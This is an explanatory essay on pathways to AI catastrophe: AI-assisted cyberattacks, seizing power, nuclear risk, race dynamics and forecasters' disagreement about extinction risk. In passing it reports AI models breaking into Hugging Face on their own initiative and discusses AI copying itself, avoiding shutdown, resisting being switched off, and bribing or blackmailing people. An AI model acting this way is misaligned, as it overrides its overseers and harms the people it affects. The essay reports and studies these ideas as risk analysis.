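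Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also invented some passwords and presented public information as secret. Outside researchers quoted in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) doubted that Claude had worked so independently. But even if Anthropic was right, the attackers were professionals, so the campaign shows that AI can save skilled attackers a lot of labour, not that it can turn unskilled people into attackers.

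Evidence for that came the following year. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they coordinated their attacks rather than for their technical skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped up to August 2026. According to the trade publication CyberScoop, these included a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for exploiting software flaws.

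These reports come from the company whose product the attackers used, and they cover only the misuse it caught. Anthropic also says it picked the most notable cases, not typical ones, so they are a poor guide to how common such attacks are. (OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but they did so on their own initiative, so that attack was not misuse.)

These operations fell far short of a catastrophe. A cyberattack could kill a tenth of humanity only indirectly, perhaps by cutting off power and food in many countries for months, and people would be repairing the damage throughout. The espionage campaign does support the claim that people would misuse AI as soon as it was good enough. But spies and thieves have much more to gain from an attack than someone who wants to kill millions, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how many people want to do that.

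### Seizing power

A small group might also use AI to take control of a country, or eventually the world, with obedient AI systems in place of the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. If nobody could ever reverse the takeover, it would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument that misuse would come first does not apply very well to plotters who want to replace an army with AI. A terrorist might need only instruction from an AI, but these plotters need systems that can do the work of whole organisations, and such systems would have many of the abilities an AI would need to take over by itself. This kind of misuse and an AI takeover might therefore become possible at about the same time.

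The usual safeguards would also be less useful, because filters and background checks protect against outsiders. The people best placed to seize power would be those running an AI company or a government with access to its systems, and they could switch the filters off.

### How the two-to-three-year forecast fared

Amodei's forecast covered July 2025 to July 2026. He was right that AI would become much better at science, but his more specific prediction, that AI might fill in every missing step, had probably not come true when that period began. The trial that Hong and colleagues started in June 2025 came close to the conditions he had described because its models had no filters. The models still gave wrong advice, and novices who used them were no more likely to finish.

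The rest of the period is harder to judge because models improved after the trial. WDBO, an American broadcaster, reported in 2026 that Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. That shows some users were trying, but not that they would have succeeded.

The lack of a biological attack is weak evidence against the forecast. The forecast assumed that certain kinds of safeguards would be missing, and developers had added safeguards of that kind. Such attacks were also so rare that even a fivefold increase could easily have gone unnoticed for years. If the chance of a large epidemic was 1.5% a year, as experts estimated, there was a 96% chance of three years passing without one.

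In his 2023 testimony, Amodei named cybersecurity among the fields in which he feared large-scale misuse, but he was most worried about biology and described research only on that. His warning about cyberattacks held up better. Within the period he was discussing, a state-backed group used AI to carry out most of an espionage campaign, and by the end of that period Anthropic was finding serious operations run by students. Someone who read the testimony as a warning about biology would have prepared first for the danger that developed more slowly.

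## The view that rivalry or war would bring the disaster

Rivals can bring about a disaster that none of them wants, whereas misuse requires somebody who wants to do harm. People who worried about rivalry made two separate claims. One was that AI could help cause a war, which humans would fight with nuclear or other weapons. The other was that a race between developers would push them to cut safety work, which would make every other kind of AI disaster more likely and bring it sooner. The war could happen even if every AI system worked as intended, and the race could lead to an AI takeover without any war.

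*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists war between great powers as one of four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. A state might attack deliberately, because AI gave it a large advantage from striking first or because it feared that a rival was pulling ahead. It might also enter a war unintentionally if AI made a crisis escalate faster than people could manage. Dafoe listed misaligned AI separately, but thought that danger was probably much greater if laboratories and countries were racing, since safety measures take time and resources.

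### How AI could weaken nuclear deterrence

In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example, AI weakened nuclear deterrence by helping one state track another's missiles. Accurate modern weapons can destroy missiles in fixed silos, so the major nuclear powers also keep missiles on submarines or on launchers that move by road or rail. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) asked whether AI could make those missiles vulnerable too by 2040. Their study for RAND drew on three workshops in 2017, each with 15 to 19 participants, many of them specialists in AI or nuclear security. The participants appeared to agree that advanced AI could seriously undermine deterrence, but they disagreed about how. In one session, a group of mainly nuclear experts concluded that AI could track a rival's launchers. Another group, which included an expert on neural networks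 that generate convincing fakes, thought the rival could trick the AI.

Even after an attacker finds a mobile launcher, it can drive away while a missile is in flight. RAND calculated that a submarine whose missiles needed ten minutes to arrive would have to use three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton ones, to destroy one launcher. With accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby, one or two warheads might be enough. An attacker would therefore have to move weapons close to the launchers, and would then have only minutes to use them. A state that saw such weapons arriving might fire its own missiles before it lost them. Geist and Lohn suggested that rivals could agree to keep such weapons at a distance. Workshop participants thought monitoring this kind of hardware would be easier than controlling AI itself.

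If a state's leaders believe that a rival's AI can find their missiles, they have the same reason to launch early or build more weapons whether or not it can. Geist and Lohn thought a capability that almost worked might be more dangerous than one that did. Russia was already responding to fears of this kind. It was developing Status-6, an underwater drone that would steer itself to the American coast with an enormous nuclear warhead, and it was investing again in large silo-based missiles. Those missiles would probably not survive a first strike unaided, so Russian leaders would be under pressure to launch them while a suspected attack was still on its way. But Russia also feared American missile defences and accurate weapons in general, so AI was only part of the reason.

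AI might also mislead the leaders it advised. There has never been a nuclear exchange, so an AI adviser would have to learn from simulations and wargames. An enemy could also hack it or feed it false information. Geist and Lohn expected commanders to trust such a system anyway once it had beaten humans at military exercises. But a reliable system could prevent false alarms like the one in 1983, when Soviet equipment wrongly reported an American attack. Workshop participants thought the risk would be highest just after AI made something new possible, and would fall as people learned its limits.

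In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) worry that a state might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Several states have recently given assurances about keeping humans in the loop, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so, particularly a weaker one that was losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. It may not be a very good one, because the Soviet Union seems to have rejected the fully automatic version in favour of one that passed the decision to officers in the field, according to Geist and Lohn.

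None of these dangers requires an AI that can outthink people in general. A war could therefore come before AGI, and an agreement to stop AGI research might not prevent it.

### War over the AI itself

States might also fight to stop a rival from building superintelligence. The usual case for racing is that the United States must build it first because whoever has it could defeat everyone else, even a nuclear power. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that China and Russia can follow the same reasoning. If they expect an American system to make their nuclear deterrents useless, they have reason to destroy the data centres and chip factories before that system is finished. They might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons.

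A racing state could escape this danger if its rivals did not realise what superintelligence could do, but the case for racing assumes that they do realise it. The state could try to keep its project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think a project that large would probably be impossible to hide. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be close and the state could lose.

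Fear of nuclear retaliation is a strong reason not to attack American data centres. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival might hope to keep the fighting limited, and might prefer that gamble to permanent insecurity. Rendall and colleagues cite a different objection from the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Those countermeasures would prevent a war only if leaders believed they would work. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could each go to war expecting to win.

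Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would give its owner such an advantage should also fear a race, but they don't try to prove that belief. Their argument has less force for someone who expects AI to spread gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, because rivals could then keep up and would have less reason to panic.

### A model of the race

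The claim that racing undermines safety has a simple mathematical version. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum called µ. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is:

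score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. If its safety level is 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters. When µ is low, a team can easily make up for a lack of skill by lowering its safety level.

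For example, two teams might have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, with neither knowing how capable either team is. If both took full precautions, there would be no disaster and each would have a 50% chance of winning. But if one team cut its safety to 90%, it would win about 60% of the time, and its chance of winning safely would rise to about 54%. Its rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 50% safety, beyond which a team would lose more through its own accidents than it gained in speed. The chance of disaster is then 50%. Each team's chance of winning safely has fallen from 50% to 25%, and neither can improve it alone.

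In this case, the risk rises to 67% if the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half of it. Even the most capable team possible therefore takes no more care than it did without this knowledge, and weaker teams take larger risks to catch up. The risk is also 67% if both teams know both capabilities. The leader then sets its safety level equal to its lead, because if it took more care, the other team could drop all precautions and overtake it. The average lead is one third, so the average safety level is too.

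The equilibrium formulas give these chances of disaster for other cases:

| Case | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and so does a technology that rewards skill more than cutting corners. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals.

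The model assumes that cutting safety work causes disasters, so it can't be evidence for that claim. It also leaves out agreements between the teams, which makes its result about information easy to misapply. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could escape the race by building trust, merging or agreeing on common aims, and they note that secrecy makes agreement harder. Information about a rival might therefore be dangerous during a race but necessary to end it. The model also doesn't predict when a disaster would happen, so the claim that a race would bring one earlier rests on the simpler point that developers who skip precautions finish sooner.

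### Whether the United States should try to win

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. Lawfare reported that he argued AGI could arrive as soon as 2027 and that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

Aschenbrenner's chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the 20-to-30-year technological lead that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people to Iraq's 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligent systems would do decades of military research in a few years, and that even nuclear weapons would not protect a country that fell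 behind. He expected China to be a serious competitor because it could build power stations faster than the United States and steal American algorithms.

Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead would make AI safer. If the United States led by two years, it could pause for six months to make sure its systems were under control, but it would not dare to if it led by only two months. He thought a treaty between equals was unrealistic, because a state that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. By contrast, nuclear treaties in the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of weapons, so a little cheating would not have decided a war. He wanted the United States to wait until it was clearly going to win before offering China a deal. He thought China would then accept because it would have no better option.

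The race model partly supports him. When every team knows every team's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 40%, and one that leads by 0.8 chooses 80%. But halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. A plan to dominate China could easily increase enmity, which would cancel some of the benefit of a larger lead. Dafoe thought it plausible that a close race was more dangerous, but asked whether the conclusion was robust and cited an economic model in which a race is most intense when the competitors are far apart.

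Katzke and Futerman think states deciding whether to race for superintelligence face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does and races only because it fears the other will not. They reject Aschenbrenner's picture of a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 7, both racing at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 0. It should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 11, it should race however much it trusted its rival.

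The dispute therefore depends largely on whether winning the race would be better than having no race. Katzke and Futerman thought it would be worse. In their view, the winner might be attacked before it won, lose control of its system, or give whoever ran the system too much power for democracy to survive. Aschenbrenner took all of these dangers seriously but feared a Chinese victory more. Katzke and Futerman also thought a ban would be easier to verify than he did, because they expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI.

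In a trust dilemma, a persuasive forecast that the other side will race can start a race. If American leaders in the example above came to see a 30% chance that China would hold back, rather than a 50% chance, they would switch from restraint to racing even though China had done nothing. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely by treating AI as a matter of national security. The critique draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that states failed to remove existential threats in the twentieth century because they put defending the nation ahead of protecting humanity.

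Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Aschenbrenner had predicted this and the critics had feared it, but the timing doesn't show that the essay influenced the commission. Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024 that the idea was gaining influence in American politics but had not yet changed military or industrial policy much.

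### Why this pathway is hard to date

Forecasters can extrapolate the growth of computing power, but they have no similar trend to follow for a war or a treaty, which may depend on the decisions of a few leaders. Aschenbrenner (2024) nevertheless predicted that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, later compared the essay's dated forecasts with events and found those about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. For example, Aschenbrenner expected the United States to guard its technology more closely, but it loosened some export controls and made commercial deals. Dubach's review is one reader's judgement, published on a personal blog, but it is consistent with the view that political decisions are harder to predict than technical trends.

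If the danger of war is greatest just after AI makes missiles easier to find, war might also depend on whether a crisis occurs in that period. If the chance of a serious crisis is 5% a year, the chance of at least one is about 19% over a four-year period and about 40% over ten years. A forecaster would need to know when the dangerous period began, how long it lasted and how often crises occurred, and governments could change all three. Aschenbrenner worried about a coincidence of this sort, because his date for AGI was also the year by which some observers thought China would be ready to invade Taiwan.

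A forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't set an earliest date for a war over it. A state that wants to stop a rival from completing a superintelligence must attack before the system exists, and might attack because it wrongly believes the rival is close. Someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away could therefore still expect a war over it within ten.

The danger from cutting safety work is somewhat easier to date, because AI cannot take over until somebody builds a system capable of it. But a race also affects when that happens, and how intense the race is depends on politics.

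### The race in 2026

By 2026 American leaders were openly describing AI as a race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's promise to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. In August Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said it was important to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The New York Times reported in September that Trump thought reining in AI required only a smart president.

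This fits the view that competition makes governments less willing to regulate AI, but it is weaker evidence that competition makes AI more dangerous. Politicians might have opposed regulation anyway for economic reasons, and a speech about winning doesn't show how much safety work a laboratory has cut.

Rendall and colleagues also write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States has been preparing for a race that China has not fully entered, and there is still time for both countries to show restraint. They recommend that the United States improve AI safety, alone and with other countries, and avoid provoking China.

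Aschenbrenner could accept the same description of China and draw the opposite conclusion. He expected China to make an extraordinary effort only once the Communist Party realised what AGI would mean for its power, so the lack of one in 2026 doesn't refute him. Starting one wouldn't settle the argument either, because Aschenbrenner predicted that China would do so and his critics warned that American racing would provoke it.

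## The view that catastrophe was remote or could not be forecast

Many superforecasters thought that they could estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe and that it was small. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor thought that nobody could estimate it well enough to guide governments. Both positions are sceptical, but they conflict, because Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies to low estimates, such as a 0.1% chance of extinction.

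### Why superforecasters thought the risk was small

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute followed up its 2022 tournament by bringing together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, records both groups' arguments in detail.

Both the sceptics and the concerned group expected AI to become powerful. The sceptics' median forecast was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group's was 88%. But the sceptics thought that much more would have to happen before such an AI killed everyone.

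The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, because people stay attached to old products and businesses take years to adopt new ones. Self-driving cars had shown that a machine can do most of a job long before it can do all of it, so a very capable AI might still depend on people for some important tasks. It might also lack good robots, and the sceptics thought it would struggle to gain power over physical resources without them.

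Killing everyone is also much harder than killing most people. The median sceptic saw a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, about ten times the group's figure for an existential catastrophe. The sceptics also saw no reason for an AI to try to kill everyone. They argued that few of the vast number of goals it could have require human extinction, and that violence is risky for whoever uses it. One sceptic pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but have never set out to eradicate them from the planet.

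The sceptics expected people to notice and respond if an AI started to cause harm. They gave a 20% chance that humanity would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, perhaps because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step gives a very small combined risk. Suppose that extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance if the earlier ones have already happened. The chance of all five is about 0.1%, which was the sceptics' median forecast when the project began. Three sceptics said that the length of this chain was their main disagreement with the other side. They also distrusted long theoretical arguments, and one cited the Y2K bug, a computer fault that many people had expected to cause chaos in 2000.

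The concerned group applied the same arithmetic to survival. If humanity survives only when five things go right, each with an 80% chance, its chance of survival is 33%. Neither calculation proves much, because the result depends on what each person lists as a step. The sceptics also have to allow for links between the steps. For example, an AI clever enough to escape from its developers is more likely than most to be clever enough to defeat an army.

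Concerned participants disputed the individual steps too. They argued that an AI could bribe or blackmail people into doing physical work for it, and that it could cause extinction as a side effect of using the planet's resources, without hunting anyone down. They also relied on a different precedent, the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

The sceptics did not find their own figures reassuring. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

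### Why Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments owe people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that no method can justify a particular probability of extinction from AI. They do not object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing those drivers takes some judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

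A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is to estimate how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain. Even if that comparison were sound, it would not help predict whether people would lose control of AGI.

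Forecasters must therefore rely on judgement, and their judgements in the 2022 tournament differed enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine a forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and a rival who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the rival is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Under a common logarithmic scoring rule, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the better forecaster had a 95% chance of scoring higher.

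That figure assumes that the two forecast different events, so luck hides most of the difference between them. If both forecast the same events, a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 questions would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Testing people on rare events may therefore be less hopeless than the thought experiment implies. But someone who is good at estimating the chance of rare floods or epidemics could still be wrong about AI.

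Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear a catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives forecasters a reason to avoid very low estimates. It gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who puts 0% on something that then happens, while putting 1% on something practically impossible barely worsens a forecaster's score.

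An exaggerated estimate could lead to costly policies. A 1% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which might seem to justify stopping AI development. At 0.01%, the expected loss is 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that most policymakers can interpret such numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the United States Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, about a thousand times what Narayanan and Kapoor would consider optimistic.

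Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development. They see more value in forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, if forecasters define these clearly. In 2024 Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined a match by performance in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

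### Whether governments can do without an estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) asks by how much. Hickman, who co-wrote the report on the 2023 project and then moved to Metaculus, argues that anyone with a view on AI policy relies on some estimate of the risk. Other people may not know what someone means by a "negligible" risk, but a number is clear enough to dispute.

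Hickman cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an unusual event that forecasters handled well. On 15 December 2021, when the magazine *Foreign Policy* suggested that Russia probably wouldn't attack, Metaculus users put the chance at 34%. On 11 February they raised it to 70%, and the invasion began 13 days later. This supports giving probabilities to events that look unique. But the forecasters had many earlier wars to learn from and found out within weeks whether they were right, while anyone forecasting human extinction has neither advantage.

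Another of Hickman's examples shows how easily people misjudge small probabilities. She imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise this to one in a thousand after a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. Together, the last two figures imply a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate.

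Hickman also thinks people who have predicted AI progress well deserve more trust on its dangers. So far, though, the 2022 tournament has shown no link between how accurate forecasters' short-term predictions were and their views on long-term risk.

Governments have to choose a policy even without a reliable forecast, and leaving AI unrestricted is one option. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also make sense if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, put the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom.

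Governments need a more precise estimate of the risk for some policies than for others. Suppose a safety test is justified if the risk is above 0.01%, and a ban on advanced AI only if the risk is above 5%. Somebody who puts the risk at 0.1% and somebody who puts it at 25% would both support the test, so the government could require it without deciding who was right. They would disagree about the ban, so the government would have to decide between their estimates if it was considering one.

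Another commenter found it unclear how forecasts of AI risk account for people's efforts to prevent it. If scientists were certain to deflect every dangerous asteroid, a forecast that counted their efforts would put the risk of extinction from asteroids at almost zero, even though the asteroids would still need to be deflected. Similarly, superforecasters who gave a low figure partly because they expected society to respond to dangerous AI had not shown that a response was unnecessary.

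### What eight weeks of argument changed

After the 2022 tournament, some readers suspected that the sceptics had never heard the best arguments for concern. Rosenberg and colleagues designed the 2023 project partly to test this. They chose sceptics who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

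The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays on AI risk, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views. By the end, each group could describe the other's main arguments well.

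After the debate, the two groups still disagreed about as much as before. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to policymakers' response to AI risk rather than to the debate. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI.

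The project defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion. This definition excludes a future in which AI permanently rules a large human population. One concerned participant lowered their forecast partly because they had come to think such a takeover was more likely than extinction or a collapse of that kind.

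Among AI specialists more widely, those who know less about safety research do seem to worry less. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics. One question asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and preserve themselves. It was new to 63% of respondents or familiar only by name. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit the paper's own table.)

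Field found that respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people could always switch off, while others expected advanced AI to behave like an agent and resist. Those who saw it as a tool tended to know less about safety research, and the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with its ideas. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

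Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, mostly from Field's own fellowship programme. They knew the ideas well and worried a lot, so they may account for much of the link between familiarity and worry. It is also unclear whether learning about safety research makes people worry or worried people choose to learn about it.

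The sceptics in the 2023 project had studied the arguments for weeks and could explain them, so unfamiliarity can't account for their low estimates. But the organisers had picked people who already disagreed strongly, and an engineer who had never heard the arguments might be easier to persuade.

### How one question could close 5% of the gap

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. Most of these questions were due to be answered by 2030. With the organisers, they came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The best shared crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world.

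Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much the answer would narrow the disagreement, on average, for each of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The 5% figure is for the median pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake put the chance of a yes at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. The researchers combined these into a single probability of 22%.

| METR's conclusion | Chance | Blake's forecast of catastrophe | Yael's forecast of catastrophe | Gap in percentage points |
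| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not yet known | | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Yes | 22% | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| No | 78% | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The expected gap after METR's conclusion is the average of the last two gaps, weighted by their chances:

(0.22 × 30.3) + (0.78 × 19.2) ≈ 21.6 percentage points

This is about one percentage point less than the original gap, a reduction of just under 5%. The published figure is 5.35% because Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic measure, which gives more weight to differences between small probabilities.

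If the answer was yes, Blake and Yael would disagree more than before, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake's view would hardly change. Their disagreement would shrink on average only because the answer would probably be no, which would reassure Yael.

The result also depends on the combined probability of 22%. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the average gap stays the same, because her original forecast already allows for both answers. If Blake's 15% is right, the average gap shrinks by about 8%. A person with consistent forecasts can't expect new evidence to move them towards their opponent on average, so a small figure doesn't mean the next few years' evidence will be unimportant. A series of surprises might close much more of the gap, but the researchers didn't ask about combinations of events.

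There is little evidence that people can make accurate conditional forecasts like these. For one question, participants had to imagine that AI had killed people in two separate events by 2030, with more deaths in the second. The concerned group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe in that case was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, and 17% when they spent about an hour on a similar version.

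### Why each group's cruxes would not move the other

The events that would most change one group's forecasts often had little or no effect on the other's. The table gives the median forecast of an existential catastrophe if each event happened by 2030.

| Event | Concerned group | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None assumed | 25% | 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 6% | 0.1% |
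| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI-caused extinction at 5% or more | 28% | 1% |
| Top superforecasters give a more than 90% chance that technology able to wipe out humanity will exist by 2100 | 25% | 0.75% |

Part of the reason is that the groups trusted different people. Participants would have taken a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of strong new evidence. They had less reason to do so when people whose reasoning they already considered poor changed their minds.

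The groups also saw different obstacles to a catastrophe. A solution to alignment would greatly relieve somebody who expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone. It would matter less to somebody who thinks killing everyone is nearly impossible this century, but that person would become more worried if a new weapon made it possible. Such a weapon would not surprise most of the concerned participants, who already assumed that a superintelligence would find some way to kill everyone.

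Even within a group, participants disagreed about what some events would imply. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten thought an existential catastrophe would be more likely, eight thought it would be less likely, and four saw no effect. Such growth could mean that AI had become dangerously powerful, or that people had learned to control powerful AI.

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that humans would survive alongside something much cleverer than themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, based on an interview with Karger, adds that the sceptics generally considered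 the world more resilient and that the groups disagreed about humanity's ability to regulate AI.

### Similar harm in different centuries

The groups' forecasts were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of harm over the next thousand years. They counted any of three outcomes caused by AI or its misuse: human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in people's average rating of their lives to below 4 out of 10. The table gives the median estimate of the chance that at least one of these would happen in each period.

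| Period | Sceptics | Concerned group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median. The concerned group placed about nine-tenths of the risk before 2100, while the sceptics placed about a fifth before then. Much of their disagreement about severe harm was therefore about timing.

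Much of the sceptics' 30% may have come from harm that most people would survive. They gave a 0.02% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 12%. But they gave a slightly higher chance than the concerned group, 4% compared with 2%, that misuse of AI would make people's lives much worse by then.

Participants also said when they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the question covered people who followed the advice of loyal AI systems or who gradually became machines. Some sceptics expected humans and AI to merge, so part of the 405-year gap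 may come from the question's wording.

The groups nearly agreed that AI would surpass humans at almost all mental work by 2100, which makes the rest of their disagreement harder to explain. The sceptics thought humans could stay in charge for centuries after that, since AI might still lack physical abilities, depend on people for some tasks, or remain a tool. Many concerned participants expected human-level AI to speed up AI research and leave humans far behind soon afterwards. The sceptics' doubt that this would happen so quickly was one of their main reasons for placing most of the danger after 2100.

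## When dangerous capabilities would arrive, and how suddenly

Both groups in the 2023 project expected AI to surpass people at almost all mental work by 2100, but that forecast is compatible with very different futures. If AI able to take over the world arrives in 2070, people have decades to misuse weaker systems, fight a war over them, or learn how to control them. If it arrives in 2030, a few months after merely useful systems, there is little time for any of this. A forecaster's view of when dangerous capabilities will arrive, and how suddenly, therefore affects which catastrophe they expect as well as when they expect it.

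### Asking AI researchers

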